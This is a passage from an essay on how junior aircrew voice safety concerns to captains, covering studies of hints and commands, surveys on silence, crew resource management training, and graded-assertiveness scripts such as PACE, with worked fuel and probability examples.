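The captains' ratings roughly matched what first officers had written in the first study, except for commands. The first officers' ratings matched the captains' wording less closely. First officers gave commands, the captains' most common form, a rather low rating, and the three forms that first officers liked best made up only 27% of what captains wrote.

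The nine-point effectiveness scale took account of crew climate as well as how well a remark suited the problem. The top mark went to a remark that was "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate," and the lowest to one that was "tactless, excessive or inappropriate." A rude command that worked instantly could therefore get a poor score. Counting the climate is reasonable, since the two pilots have to go on working together and may need to correct each other again. But it means the ratings do not show that hints get faster or more reliable action. Pilots also rated hints higher when the mistake was embarrassing than when it was minor, as one would expect if they were partly rating how hurtful the correction would be.

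The set-up also removed the main danger of a hint, which is that the listener may miss its meaning. The pilots had just read a description of their mistake, so they could hardly misunderstand "Clearance was to 9000!" A captain in flight usually doesn't know he has made a mistake. The study measured how willingly pilots would accept a correction they already understood, but not how often they would understand one in flight.

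That limitation is a much bigger problem for hints than for crew obligation statements. "I think we need to deviate right about now" names the action, so the captain has little to work out. It also appeals to a shared duty, so the captain can turn the airplane without taking orders from a subordinate.

Pilots also rated remarks with a reason as more effective than remarks without one, and just as direct. A reason gives the listener something to check, which is useful if the speaker is wrong. First officers seem to know that reasons help. According to Fischer, 83% of the commands they wrote came with other material, typically a justification, compared with 68% of the commands captains wrote.

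### The case against always using commands

Fischer argues against having juniors give orders when soft suggestions fail, because a captain may take an order from a subordinate as a threat and refuse it. A junior then has to balance the risk that the captain will miss a hint against the risk that the captain will understand a command but reject it. The argument is plausible, and the low ratings for commands fit it, but neither the writing task nor the ratings recorded a captain refusing anything.

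Captains' commands have a drawback too. Fischer suggests that a first officer who receives an unexplained order may carry it out without checking whether it is right, or may find it harder to challenge the captain afterward. A captain who says why he wants a turn makes it easier for the first officer to notice if the reason is mistaken.

Krifka and colleagues analyzed about 6,900 short stretches of speech from five simulated flights by crews whose performance others had already rated. The poorly rated crews gave commands more often, and the good crews used polite expressions slightly more often. The researchers note that five crews are far too few for a statistical test, and a crew that is falling behind may simply need more orders. The study counted softened requests as commands, so the result shows how often people told each other what to do but is weak evidence of how blunt they were.

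Their more interesting result was that when the workload became heavy during the flight, the good crews used fewer polite expressions and the poor crews used more. If that held up in a larger sample, it would suggest that good crews can safely be polite because they know when to stop.

There is a similar dispute in medicine. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* had a team leader make poor decisions in simulated obstetric emergencies and then asked the others how they had responded. The junior staff seldom challenged the leader outright, mainly, they said, because the patient was awake and could hear them. The study criticizes earlier writers for dismissing indirect challenges because of a few famous disasters. This objection also applies to cockpits, since a hint that works prevents the crash that would have led to a published transcript. Nobody has counted how often captains have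 changed course after a hint such as "That return looks mean."

### Later studies of accident recordings

Much of the newer research on speaking up comes from hospitals. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review of teams that work under pressure, covers 26 studies published between 2006 and 2019. Of these, 22 were about health care and only two were about aviation, both of them surveys.

The largest later study of cockpit recordings is Noort, Reader and Gillespie's *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), which covers 172 accident transcripts from 1962 to 2018, with 14,128 turns of conversation by identified crew members. Coders marked every turn in which someone raised a hazard, then read the next three turns to see whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it. Somebody in the crew had raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents.

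This finding is a useful correction to the idea that crews crash because nobody says anything, but the count includes remarks by captains as well as juniors, and some that came far too late. On United 173, for example, the engines were already failing when the first officer told the captain that they could not make any airport. The coders' consistency was only moderate to good, and the researchers checked it on just two transcripts.

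In 82 of the accidents, every response to a warning was favorable, but the airplane still crashed. Sometimes the warning had come too late. On one Scandinavian flight, the crew understood the problem but could do nothing about it because the engines had ingested ice. Softer or harder wording would have made little difference in such cases.

Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less well to juniors than to captains, but the printed statistics are inconsistent. An F-value of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.25, but the paper prints 0.002. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the finding is doubtful until someone reruns the analysis on the data, which the researchers have made available.

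Their result on national culture bears on the argument over Avianca. Juniors at airlines from countries with high power distance raised hazards less often, and a rise of 50 points on Hofstede's scale cut the odds by about a third. Captains at those airlines, however, were not noticeably worse at listening when a junior did speak. The researchers used the airline's country because they didn't know the pilots' nationalities.

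None of this directly tests the effect of soft wording, because Noort and colleagues left the assertiveness of the wording for later work. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (2025) goes a little further. It sorts 172 remarks that crews, controllers and a passenger made about danger, and includes a "muted voice" category for people who only hinted. It focuses mainly on how others responded, and it also counts mistaken warnings, such as a controller's instruction to the wrong airplane.

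Transcripts in the 2021 study show why the softness of a warning alone is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. Before TWA flight 514 hit high ground, the first officer hinted vaguely at a problem, complaining, "I hate the altitude jumping around," and the captain, who was looking for the ground, did not respond. On an Aeroflot flight, the co-pilot named the exact action he wanted, saying, "No, let's … go around," but the captain asked why and agreed too late. On Kalitta flight 808, the engineer first remarked that they were not getting their airspeed back, then gave the pilots a plain command, "keep your airspeed up." The pilots ignored both because they were busy looking for a strobe light.

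## Why doubtful juniors soften warnings or stay silent

The first officers Fischer studied relied mostly on hints even when the risk was high, although a crash would kill them along with the captain. Their reluctance is understandable because most worries on an airliner come to nothing. A junior who voices a mistaken worry looks foolish or disrespectful that day, whereas silence harms him only if the danger is real.

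### What a false alarm costs

In *Order in the Cockpit*, Pope (1988) imagines a captain of few words who lets the airplane drift 20 degrees off course and then climbs 700 feet without saying why. The other pilot, a junior employee anxious to make a good impression, wonders whether the captain is ill and asks, "Are you all right, sir?" The captain sneers, "Of course!" The junior stops suspecting illness, and the airplane goes into another turn.

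A junior pilot who acts on a suspicion risks more than being sneered at. In another of Pope's scenarios, a captain fails to answer two warnings during an approach, and the other pilot grabs the controls. The captain then comes to, doesn't remember anything going wrong, and doesn't let go of the controls.

The company can also punish a junior. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, argued that the threat of reprisal will stifle junior crew members unless senior management openly backs them. Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, also reported that copilots at one major airline had a secret club, the Green Eagles, whose joke code of ethics included the instruction "Speak very, very softly when you speak to your Captain."

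A simple inequality compares these costs with the benefit of speaking. Let p be the junior's estimate of the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that speaking up would avert it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost to the junior of a false alarm. Speaking is worthwhile when

p × s × L > (1 − p) × c

Doubt lowers p, which shrinks the left side and enlarges the right. A steep authority gradient raises c, and it lowers s if the captain seldom listens to juniors. Doubt and rank also increase each other's effect, because the expected loss from a false alarm is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 2 points with an easygoing captain and 10 with a harsh one. A junior who is 90% sure expects to lose 0.2 points with the first captain and 1 with the second. A junior who is 30% sure expects to lose 1.4 and 7. The harsh captain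 therefore adds seven times as much to the doubtful junior's expected loss as to the confident one's.

But embarrassment is a poor reason to stay silent when a crash is possible. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 points and a warning works half the time, even the harsh captain should deter only a junior who thinks the chance of danger is below about 0.2%. A junior who thinks the chance is 30% and still keeps quiet either hasn't seen that lives are at stake or isn't calculating at all.

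Habit may be part of the reason juniors stay silent. Most of the slips a first officer notices are harmless, so keeping quiet usually has no bad consequences. Foushee, in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, argued that captains who rebuff their copilots can "condition" them not to speak, even to later captains who would have listened. He cited a confidential report from a copilot whose captain kept ignoring a speed limit from air traffic control. The captain said, "I'll do what I want," and later, after the controller told them they had nearly hit another airplane, he told the copilot to "just look out the damn window."

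American Airlines tried to change the incentives by making silence an offense. It wrote in its flight manual, which Besco quotes, that a captain could disregard a first officer's advice but that the first officer "will nevertheless be held responsible for always offering such advice." The paragraph dated from the mid-1960s or earlier. It made silence risky for the first officer even on flights where nothing went wrong, and it gave him a reason to speak that did not insult the captain.

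### What a hedge tells the captain

Hedging makes a false alarm less damaging to the person who raises it. A first officer who says "Maybe I'm misreading this" has already partly conceded the point if the captain disagrees. Speaking gently can also make the listener more receptive. In a review of workplace research, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) reports that managers are more likely to endorse a suggestion when the speaker's tone is respectful and friendly.

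Juniors who are sure of their facts have the same incentives as doubtful ones to soften a warning or stay silent. Foushee describes a twin-engine jet that slid off the end of a runway after approaching about 60 knots too fast. The evidence indicated that the first officer knew about the speed, but he made only a sheepish remark about a possible tailwind.

When a junior hedges a warning, the captain should consider how deferential the cockpit is before judging how sure the junior is. Suppose that juniors raise 200 concerns, and that they are confident about 100 of them and unsure about the other 100. In a candid cockpit, they would hedge 10% of the concerns they are confident about and 90% of those they are unsure about. The captain would hear 100 hedged concerns, and the juniors would be confident about 10 of them, or 10%. In a deferential cockpit, they would hedge 80% of the concerns they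 are confident about and 95% of the others. The captain would then hear 175 hedged concerns, and the juniors would be confident about 80 of them, or about 46%.

| Invented figures | Candid cockpit | Deferential cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Confident juniors who hedge | 10% | 80% |
| Unsure juniors who hedge | 90% | 95% |
| Share of all warnings with a hedge | 50% | 87.5% |
| Chance that a hedging junior is confident | 10% | 46% |
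| Chance that a plain-spoken junior is confident | 90% | 80% |

A captain who ignores deference will put the chance that a hedging junior is actually confident at 10%, when it is 46%. Suppose that confident juniors are right 80% of the time and unsure ones 20%. The captain will then put the probability of real danger at 26%, when it should be 47%. If he knew only that a junior had raised a concern, he should have put it at 50%, so in a deferential cockpit the hedge should barely change his estimate.

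The example leaves out juniors who say nothing. If deference also silences half of the unsure juniors and a tenth of the confident ones, the captain hears roughly 72 hedged warnings from confident juniors and 48 from unsure ones, which makes a hedging junior more likely to be confident than unsure.

These results assume that half of concerned juniors are confident. If only a fifth were, the chance that a junior who hedged was confident would be about 3% in the candid cockpit and 17% in the deferential one. The captain who ignored deference would still discount the hedged warning too much, but he would usually be right that the speaker had doubts.

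Some evidence suggests that listeners can make this kind of correction. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" go deaf soon or "possibly" suffer from insomnia, two conditions that were about equally common. Participants judged how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether he had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to be tactful.

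For deafness, 60% thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who thought he was being tactful about deafness put the best-fitting probability at 74% on average, and those who thought he was unsure put it at 55%. The 295 people who thought he was unsure both times gave almost the same figure for the two conditions, 56% and 57%. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* cites later experiments in which listeners who assumed a speaker was being polite or cautious also raised their estimates of the odds of a bad outcome.

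A captain hears from someone with less experience, often while busy, whereas these patients knew that the doctor was the expert and had bad news to break, and they had time to think about his motives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, Bonnefon and two colleagues argue that working out whether someone is being polite takes extra mental effort and leaves the listener less certain. They suggest training pilots to treat a polite tone as a warning signal. This would help only if deference sounds different from doubt, and in the example's deferential cockpit almost everybody hedges.

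### Doubt about the facts, directness about the action

Many hedges express real doubt, which is a good argument for leaving them alone. In the candid cockpit, nine in ten speakers who hedge are unsure, so a hedge gives the captain useful information. If an airline taught all its first officers to sound certain, its captains would lose this information and might learn to discount plain warnings as well.

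A junior can keep the information and still be direct, because being unsure of a fact is different from being unsure what to do about it. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that another airplane is on the runway does not know whether it is there, but he can be certain that the takeoff should wait. Waiting costs a minute or two, and a collision could kill everyone aboard both airplanes. (Late in the takeoff roll the sum changes, because stopping at high speed is dangerous too.)

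At Portland, the engineer could have said, "I haven't worked out how long three thousand pounds will last. We need to head for the airport while I do." In the first sentence, the engineer admits doubt about a specific fact. The second is a crew obligation statement, the form that captains in Fischer and Orasanu's study preferred to commands. A pilot who says only "I am uncomfortable" leaves the captain to work out what to do.

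Sometimes a junior can see a problem but doesn't know how to fix it. In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine and crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. According to HuffPost, flight attendants could see flames coming from the other engine but did not tell the pilots. British investigators concluded that the accident might have been avoided if any of those who saw the fire had taken some initiative. A flight attendant could hardly have told the pilots which engine to shut down, but could have said without hedging, "There are flames coming from the left engine," and that would have been enough.

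### Silence at one European airline

Many concerns never reach the captain in any wording. Bienefeld and Grote's *Silence That May Kill* (2012) used an online survey to ask 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they had safety concerns. They said they had stayed silent about half the time. HuffPost misreports this as 48% of crew members having kept quiet at least once, which would mean much less silence.

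The crew members rated how often they spoke up from 0 (never) to 100 (always), then gave one or more reasons for staying silent on one occasion they remembered. A purser is the chief flight attendant. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog digest of the study, reproduces the figures.

| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
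| Average rating for speaking up | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Lack of experience | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

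The 87 and 31 figures measure different things, so the gap between them is weaker evidence than it seems that rank silences people. Bienefeld and Grote defined speaking up as something a person does toward someone of higher status, but a captain has no superior on board, and correcting a first officer is part of his job. More surprisingly, flight attendants rank below first officers but reported speaking up nearly twice as often. They can often take a concern to the purser, who is less intimidating than a captain, though the survey figures don't show whether this is the reason.

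Fear of punishment is the main reason cabin crew stay silent, but it ranks only fifth among first officers. Their most common reason was fear of damaging a relationship, and captains gave it even more often. Captains outrank everyone aboard, so rank cannot be the whole explanation. Two pilots have to work together for the rest of the flight, and a quarrel has practical consequences. According to AIN's *ACSF Forum Highlights Good Work Culture* (2022), researchers found that pilots are about 50% less likely to share information when they do not get along. A first officer who lets a small error pass to keep the peace may be protecting his chance of being heard later, which is sensible unless the error proves serious.

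The survey is weaker evidence about doubt. The closest reason on its list was lack of experience, which only 13% of first officers gave. But the questions were about information that respondents considered critical to safety, so a first officer who noticed something odd, decided that the captain must know best and forgot about it would have had no reason to report it.

It also relied on people's memories and covered one airline, though one with a good safety record and better training than most, according to HuffPost. Age, sex and length of service made no detectable difference to how often people spoke up. In a more recent survey reported by AIN, 75% of first officers said that flight deck culture had made them hesitate to raise a safety concern, and 57% had felt silenced after raising one. These figures include anyone who had the experience even once, so they do not measure how often it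 happens.

*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* examined how status relates to speaking up, using answers from 1,490 crew members of a European airline. The link between the two was largely accounted for by "psychological safety", a person's sense that speaking will not bring humiliation or punishment. Psychological safety also largely accounted for the link between speaking up and how welcoming crew members found their leader. This suggests that a captain can make juniors feel safer about raising a false alarm without giving up any authority. But the same people reported both their sense of safety and their behavior, and someone who has spoken up without trouble will feel safer afterward.

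Not every study finds that rank matters. A research review reported by Flight Safety Foundation mentions a 2010 study in which captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge the other pilot's errors.

### Trust in the captain's expertise

A first officer who is not afraid to speak may still stay silent because they trust the captain's judgment. Status characteristics theory, from sociology, predicts that once members of a group recognize a difference in status, they expect the higher-status person to be better at nearly everything, including tasks unrelated to rank.

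Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* describes a 1998 experiment in which Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labeled the pilot and the other the copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and even teaching ability.

The experiment had students judge people on paper, so it does not show how strong the effect is between working pilots. The ratings may also have been partly reasonable, since someone had presumably chosen one of the two for the senior job. Believing that captains are better pilots on average does harm only when a junior treats that belief as evidence about a particular fact that the captain may not have noticed.

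Suppose a first officer's instruments make him 60% sure of a danger, and the captain carries on calmly. Suppose also that captains who have looked at the same instruments carry on in 20% of real dangers and 90% of false alarms. If this captain has looked, the first officer should lower his estimate to 25%. If the captain hasn't looked, his calm isn't evidence about the danger, and the estimate should stay at 60%. The first officer usually can't tell whether the captain has looked, so he needs to ask what the captain has seen.

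Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* summarizes an experiment in which Fabre and colleagues tested whether a captain can sway a junior's decision. Seventeen student pilots near the end of their training decided whether to land or abort in 50 scenarios, first alone and then beside a professional captain. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and chose to land in all but the most extreme cases. According to the abstract of *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, the captain's presence alone affected the students' choices. Because every student decided alone first, some of the change could have come from practice. Fabre writes in The Conversation that the captain flew the Airbus A380 for Air France, which would impress most students.

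A confidential report that Foushee quotes gives an unusually clear example of a warning softened by trust and habit rather than fear. A copilot noticed that his captain was climbing through 21,000 feet, their assigned altitude. He mentioned it, "but not forcefully enough and he did not hear me." He then mentioned it again and pointed at the altimeter. The captain, who had misread the instrument by 1,000 feet, descended at once. The copilot wrote that this captain was very approachable and that he had "no real reason to hold back". He blamed a habit, which he thought many copilots shared, of double-checking everything before saying anything to a captain.

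Fear of punishment or of damaging a relationship doesn't explain that delay. A promise of no reprisals would help a first officer who is afraid, but this copilot needed to trust his own reading of the altimeter sooner. Assertiveness can also backfire, as Fischer warned, and Psych Safety's summary of the 1998 paper mentions one case in which it increased hostility.

### Captains who feigned incapacitation

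In a simulator study at a major airline, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains secretly feign subtle incapacitation during the final approach, in bad weather with poor visibility. A subtly incapacitated pilot looks normal but no longer functions properly. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because, as Foushee puts it, the first officers "did not take control."

Foushee offered the result as evidence that first officers are reluctant to challenge captains, but some first officers may have been too late because they did not yet know that anything was wrong. Flight Safety Foundation's *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2005) reports that crews took an average of a minute and a half to detect the problem. An airliner on final approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it would lose about 1,000 feet in that time. Crews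 that crashed also said they would not have let the crash happen in a real airplane.

Later simulator exercises had a much lower crash rate than the 25% in the 1971 study. Chapman analyzed more than 1,300 sessions in which the pilot at the controls became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers judged that 8 of the 500 sessions with an added system failure and 2 of the 800 without one would have ended in an accident, which is less than 1% overall.

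Chapman's crews knew in advance that somebody would become incapacitated, which removed most of their doubt about what they were seeing. It also removed the embarrassment of taking over, since that was the purpose of the exercise. The comparison therefore cannot show how much doubt and embarrassment had each contributed in 1971.

The same uncertainty applies to a 1979 accident in which a commuter airliner crashed in the northeastern United States after its captain apparently became incapacitated and the first officer failed to take control. The captain was a gruff vice-president of the company, and the first officer was a new pilot still on probation. Foushee thought the accident might not have happened if the first officer had not been intimidated. But this captain also had a history of not answering when colleagues spoke to him, so the first officer would have learned very little from his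 silence about whether he was ill.

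## What crew resource management teaches

Airlines responded to these problems with crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to use all the people and information available, including challenges from juniors. Juniors learn to raise a concern in increasingly direct steps, and captains learn to invite concerns and answer them. The early courses focused more on management theory than on what crew members should say in the cockpit.

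### From a 747 simulator to a management seminar

Some organizations trained crews as teams before anyone used the term "crew resource management". According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1995), the US military did so in the 1950s, and Pan Am began "crew concept training" in the 1970s after a series of accidents in the Pacific. United and KLM started their own programs around the same time.

In the late 1970s, H. P. Ruffell Smith had airline crews fly a realistic simulator trip for NASA at two levels of workload. In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, he reported that the number of errors varied greatly between crews and rose on average with workload. The rise in errors was unrelated to the rise in the pilots' heart rates. Since these were working airline crews, the differences between them suggested that technical qualifications alone did not keep errors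 down.

NASA then held a workshop for the airlines in 1979. Research presented there traced the human errors in most crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. NASA psychologist John Lauber called the remedy "cockpit resource management". According to Wikipedia's *Crew resource management*, he meant it to leave the chain of command in place.

Early courses concentrated on leadership and assertiveness because of the evidence investigators had. The *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2014), which the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, wrote for CRM trainers, points out that a cockpit recorder captures only sound. Investigators could infer a domineering captain or a timid first officer from a tape, but had much more trouble detecting fatigue or poor monitoring.

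*Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, by Sellards, dates the start of that airline's program to 1979. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, describes United's program of 1981 as the first comprehensive one in the United States. Consultants who trained corporate managers helped United develop it, and they modeled it on the "Managerial Grid" of the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, which rates managers on their concern for people and for production. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles in an intensive seminar. Many courses of the period also used games unrelated to flying. In "Lost on the Moon", one of the most popular, players ranked supplies by their usefulness for survival.

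Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities. They had a point, because the courses recommended general ways of dealing with people without clearly defining how to behave in a cockpit. A first officer could finish a course knowing that he was too passive and still not know what to say to a captain who was running low on fuel.

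### Five generations of training

Writing in 1999, Helmreich and colleagues divided CRM into five generations, which overlapped in time.

| Generation | Main content | Complaint or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1981 | Personal management style, leadership, assertiveness | "Charm school" |
| Second, from about 1986 | Team building, briefings, stress, awareness of the situation | "Psycho-babble", especially the word "synergy" |
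| Third, early 1990s | Automation, company culture, courses shared with cabin crew and others | May have diluted the focus on error |
| Fourth, from 1990 | CRM as part of technical training and checklists | Might obscure the reason for the behavior |
| Fifth, late 1990s | Managing error | Not yet evaluated |

The second generation of training changed the name from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management (CRM). The fourth came after the FAA offered to let airlines design their own training if they gave every crew CRM training and realistic simulator flights and made CRM part of technical instruction. Some airlines also added specific CRM behaviors to their checklists.

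The fifth generation was partly the researchers' own proposal. They wanted a justification that every pilot could accept, including the few at each airline who rejected CRM and whom colleagues called Cowboys or Drongos. They argued that everyone makes errors and that CRM gives a crew three chances to deal with them. For example, a careful briefing may prevent a pilot from entering a wrong position in the navigation computer, a cross-check may catch the error before it affects the airplane's course, and a colleague monitoring the flight path may notice it in time to limit the damage.

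The first crew resource management courses treated authoritarian captains and unassertive juniors as people with deficiencies to correct. If errors are instead seen as normal and catching them as routine work, a first officer who says "Clearance was to 9000!" is doing his job and implies much less about the captain's competence. In politeness theory's terms, his correction is less of a threat to the captain's face.

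Helmreich and colleagues also reported that American courses worked poorly in other countries. Telling juniors to be assertive may have little effect where people regard questioning a superior as disrespectful. Helmreich's group expected pilots in countries that value clear rules, such as Greece and Korea, to accept CRM more readily as a set of required behaviors. This supports using scripts, because a first officer who follows one is obeying the airline when he challenges the captain.

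### The American rules in 2026

The FAA made CRM compulsory in *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995). *Compliance dates*, in the Federal Aviation Regulations, set a deadline of March 19, 1998, for airline pilots and flight engineers and gave flight attendants and dispatchers one more year. In 2011 the FAA extended the requirement to all operators under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter flights (Federal Register, 2011).

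The Code of Federal Regulations' *Crew and dispatcher resource management training* bars airlines from using flight crew members, flight attendants or dispatchers who have not completed approved initial training. Its present wording dates from June 2024. *Pilot Professional Development*, a 2020 rule in the Federal Register, added leadership and mentoring training for captains.

US airlines must teach CRM, but the regulations leave most of the content to guidance. The main document is the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), an advisory circular that the FAA still listed as active in October 2025. Airlines do not have to follow it, and it does not prescribe a script for challenging a captain, so each airline can decide what words to teach its first officers.

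### What captains learn

A captain's part begins with the preflight briefing. The FAA describes a good one as a conversation in which the captain asks for questions, answers them directly, doesn't interrupt and talks about what "we" will do. The captain also sets out how the crew should handle departures from standard procedure. During the flight, the crew should establish "bottom lines" for safety and make sure everyone knows them.

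A bottom line makes a later challenge much easier because the junior is only reminding the captain of his own plan. At Portland, a deadline for leaving the hold would have made it easier to challenge the captain in this way.

The FAA also wants manuals and instructors to make clear that pilots will face "no negative repercussions for appropriate questioning" of each other. The NTSB had asked for such an assurance after a 1996 accident at Houston. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain had rejected the first officer's request to go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

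The promise is weakest for first officers with only a vague worry, who most need it. They may fear that the captain will decide their question was not "appropriate" if the worry turns out to be mistaken, while a first officer with a strong case can be fairly confident that his question is appropriate.

Captains also practice receiving challenges. The Civil Aviation Authority advises them to acknowledge a challenge even when they disagree with it, and perhaps to show some appreciation after the flight, because juniors who are ignored or patronized are less likely to speak next time. Courtesy is not enough, though. At Tenerife, van Zanten acknowledged his engineer's question, but if he had also tried to justify his "Oh, yes", he might have noticed that nobody had reported the runway clear.

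Crew resource management does not require the crew to vote. The handbook warns that some captains went too far in reducing the authority gradient, and it cites Delta flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas in 1988, as an example of a cockpit with too little leadership. It also describes an airplane that was damaged while the first officer was landing it in a strong, gusty crosswind. The captain said afterward that he had been thinking, "I wish I was doing this," while the first officer had been thinking, "I wish he was doing this." Neither spoke. The captain apparently kept quiet out of respect for the first officer's turn at the controls, so consideration for a subordinate had the same effect as deference to a superior.

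### What juniors learn

The FAA says crew members should state their information "with appropriate persistence until there is some clear resolution." By that standard, the Portland engineer should have kept bringing up the fuel until the captain named a time to leave.

The Civil Aviation Authority observes that most interventions are not urgent and recommends starting with a hint or question if there is time. Its example is "Looks like we are getting high – what's the plan?" The first officer mentions the problem, then asks a question the captain can answer without admitting that he had missed it.

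For an urgent problem, the handbook recommends an impersonal, specific statement, such as "We're not within the ATC height restriction, we need speed brake immediately." (Speed brakes are panels that help an airplane slow down or descend.) This example is a crew obligation statement with a reason. Some airlines reserve a phrase such as "Captain you must listen" for exceptional cases when such a statement fails.

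Graded assertiveness arranges these forms into a sequence. The best-known version is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. It probably came from Besco, since he presented it in the 1990s as a method for copilots. A thread on a pilots' forum, *Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, credits him, but the shipping news site gCaptain says PACE came from medicine, where nurses needed a way to challenge doctors.

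A low-fuel warning shows how the steps work. Suppose a jet is circling ten minutes from the runway and burning 200 pounds of fuel a minute. The first officer can work out a deadline:

- 10 × 200 = 2,000 pounds to reach the runway
- 30 × 200 = 6,000 pounds for the final reserve
- 2,000 + 6,000 = 8,000 pounds needed when the airplane leaves the hold

At 17:40 it has 10,000 pounds, which is 2,000 more than it needs, so it must leave by 17:50.

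| Step | Time | Fuel (lb) | First officer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 17:40 | 10,000 | "We've got 10,000 pounds. When do you plan to leave the hold?" |
| Alert | 17:45 | 9,000 | "We're down to 9,000. If we leave after 17:50, we'll land with less than our reserve." |
| Challenge | 17:49 | 8,200 | "We have 8,200 pounds and one minute to spare. We need to head for the airport now." |
| Emergency | 17:51 | 7,800 | "Captain, you must listen. We have 7,800 pounds and we'll land below our reserve. Turn for the airport now and declare Mayday fuel." |

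Every line states the fuel quantity, so even the gentlest gives the captain something to check. The second line adds a deadline, and the third adds an action. By the fourth, the airplane would land with at most 5,800 pounds of fuel, and the first officer gives an order that includes the words Avianca's controllers never heard.

A first officer who works out the deadline beforehand also knows when to move to the next step. Without a deadline, he has to judge after every unsatisfactory answer whether he has waited long enough, and a deferential pilot will probably wait too long.

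Probing is also a good way to deal with real doubt, because the captain may have a reason that the junior hasn't thought of. In one of the British handbook's examples, a pilot turns early toward the airport, and the monitoring pilot worries for several minutes about the airplane's speed and the traffic ahead. The pilot at the controls had already allowed for both and planned to lengthen the route later, which the monitoring pilot would have learned by asking.

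But a probe should include the fact that prompted it, which the Tenerife engineer's question did not. In gCaptain's account, a ship's third officer told the harbor pilot, "the channel goes to port, why are you using starboard rudder?" The pilot looked at the rudder indicator and out of the window, corrected the order and thanked the officer.

PACE has limits that the fuel example does not show. It gives a junior a way to press a concern, but no script could have replaced the arithmetic that was missing at Portland. It also takes time, and the Tenerife engineer had very little. The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness*, which adapts the method for ships, notes that people may not need all four steps. In an emergency, a junior may have to start with the last one.

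Some airlines apparently teach a shorter script called CUS, in which the junior pilot says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "This is a safety issue". It suits a pilot who has only a bad feeling, but none of the three phrases includes a fact about the problem or a proposed action.

### Two unanswered challenges

Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two successive challenges assumes that the other pilot is incapacitated and takes control. The rule spares first officers the problem they had in the 1971 simulator study, because they only have to count failed challenges instead of diagnosing the captain.

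One pilot's story in the Civil Aviation Authority handbook follows this pattern, though the handbook doesn't use the name. A captain had leveled off and added power but forgotten to close the speed brake. The first officer called "speed brake up" as respectfully as he could, got no answer and repeated it. Airline procedure then called for the first officer to close it himself, so he reached across. The captain slapped his hand away, told him off and closed it. After that the two men exchanged only standard calls, and the first officer thought the atmosphere would have been dangerous in an emergency.

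This captain was evidently not incapacitated, but the first officer was still right to act. The speed brake had to be closed whatever the reason for the captain's silence. The story also shows that a procedure can specify exactly what a junior pilot should do and still not protect him from the captain's anger.

The rule helps much less when the captain gives a wrong answer. A captain who says "No, continue" has responded, and a first officer who treats that disagreement as incapacity is claiming the right to overrule him. The captain at Houston answered the first officer's request to go around by refusing it.

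The airline's procedures therefore largely determine when a junior pilot may take over. The clearest cases are when the captain is visibly incapacitated, when the captain has not responded to two challenges, and when immediate danger leaves no time for a second challenge. Many airlines also let either pilot call for a go-around and require the pilot at the controls to comply. A first officer can then say "Go around" without having to take the controls or prove that the captain is wrong. An unnecessary go-around usually takes a few minutes and some fuel.

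Taking the controls is riskier, because two pilots may push them in different directions. The new pilot flying should say "I have control", and the other should confirm it and let go. The first officer in the fuel example doesn't need to take control at 17:51, because the airplane still has 39 minutes of fuel and he can keep arguing while he prepares the emergency call.

Training doesn't make the decision to take control easy. In Global Aerospace's *My Aircraft!*, an airline pilot recalls that as a Navy pilot and a flight instructor, he took control without hesitation when the other pilot did not correct a deviation he had called out. He thinks this is much harder for a young first officer flying with a very senior captain.

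### United 232 and a captain who asked for help

CRM courses rely heavily on accidents in which crews worked together badly. The Civil Aviation Authority recommends positive examples for teaching leadership, and suggests the crash of United flight 232 at Sioux City, Iowa, as one.

On July 19, 1989, part of the tail engine of a United DC-10 broke up in flight. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the airplane. The first officer, William Records, who was flying, told Captain Alfred Haynes that he couldn't control it. Haynes took over and found he couldn't either. The crew could influence the airplane's path only by changing the power of the two remaining engines.

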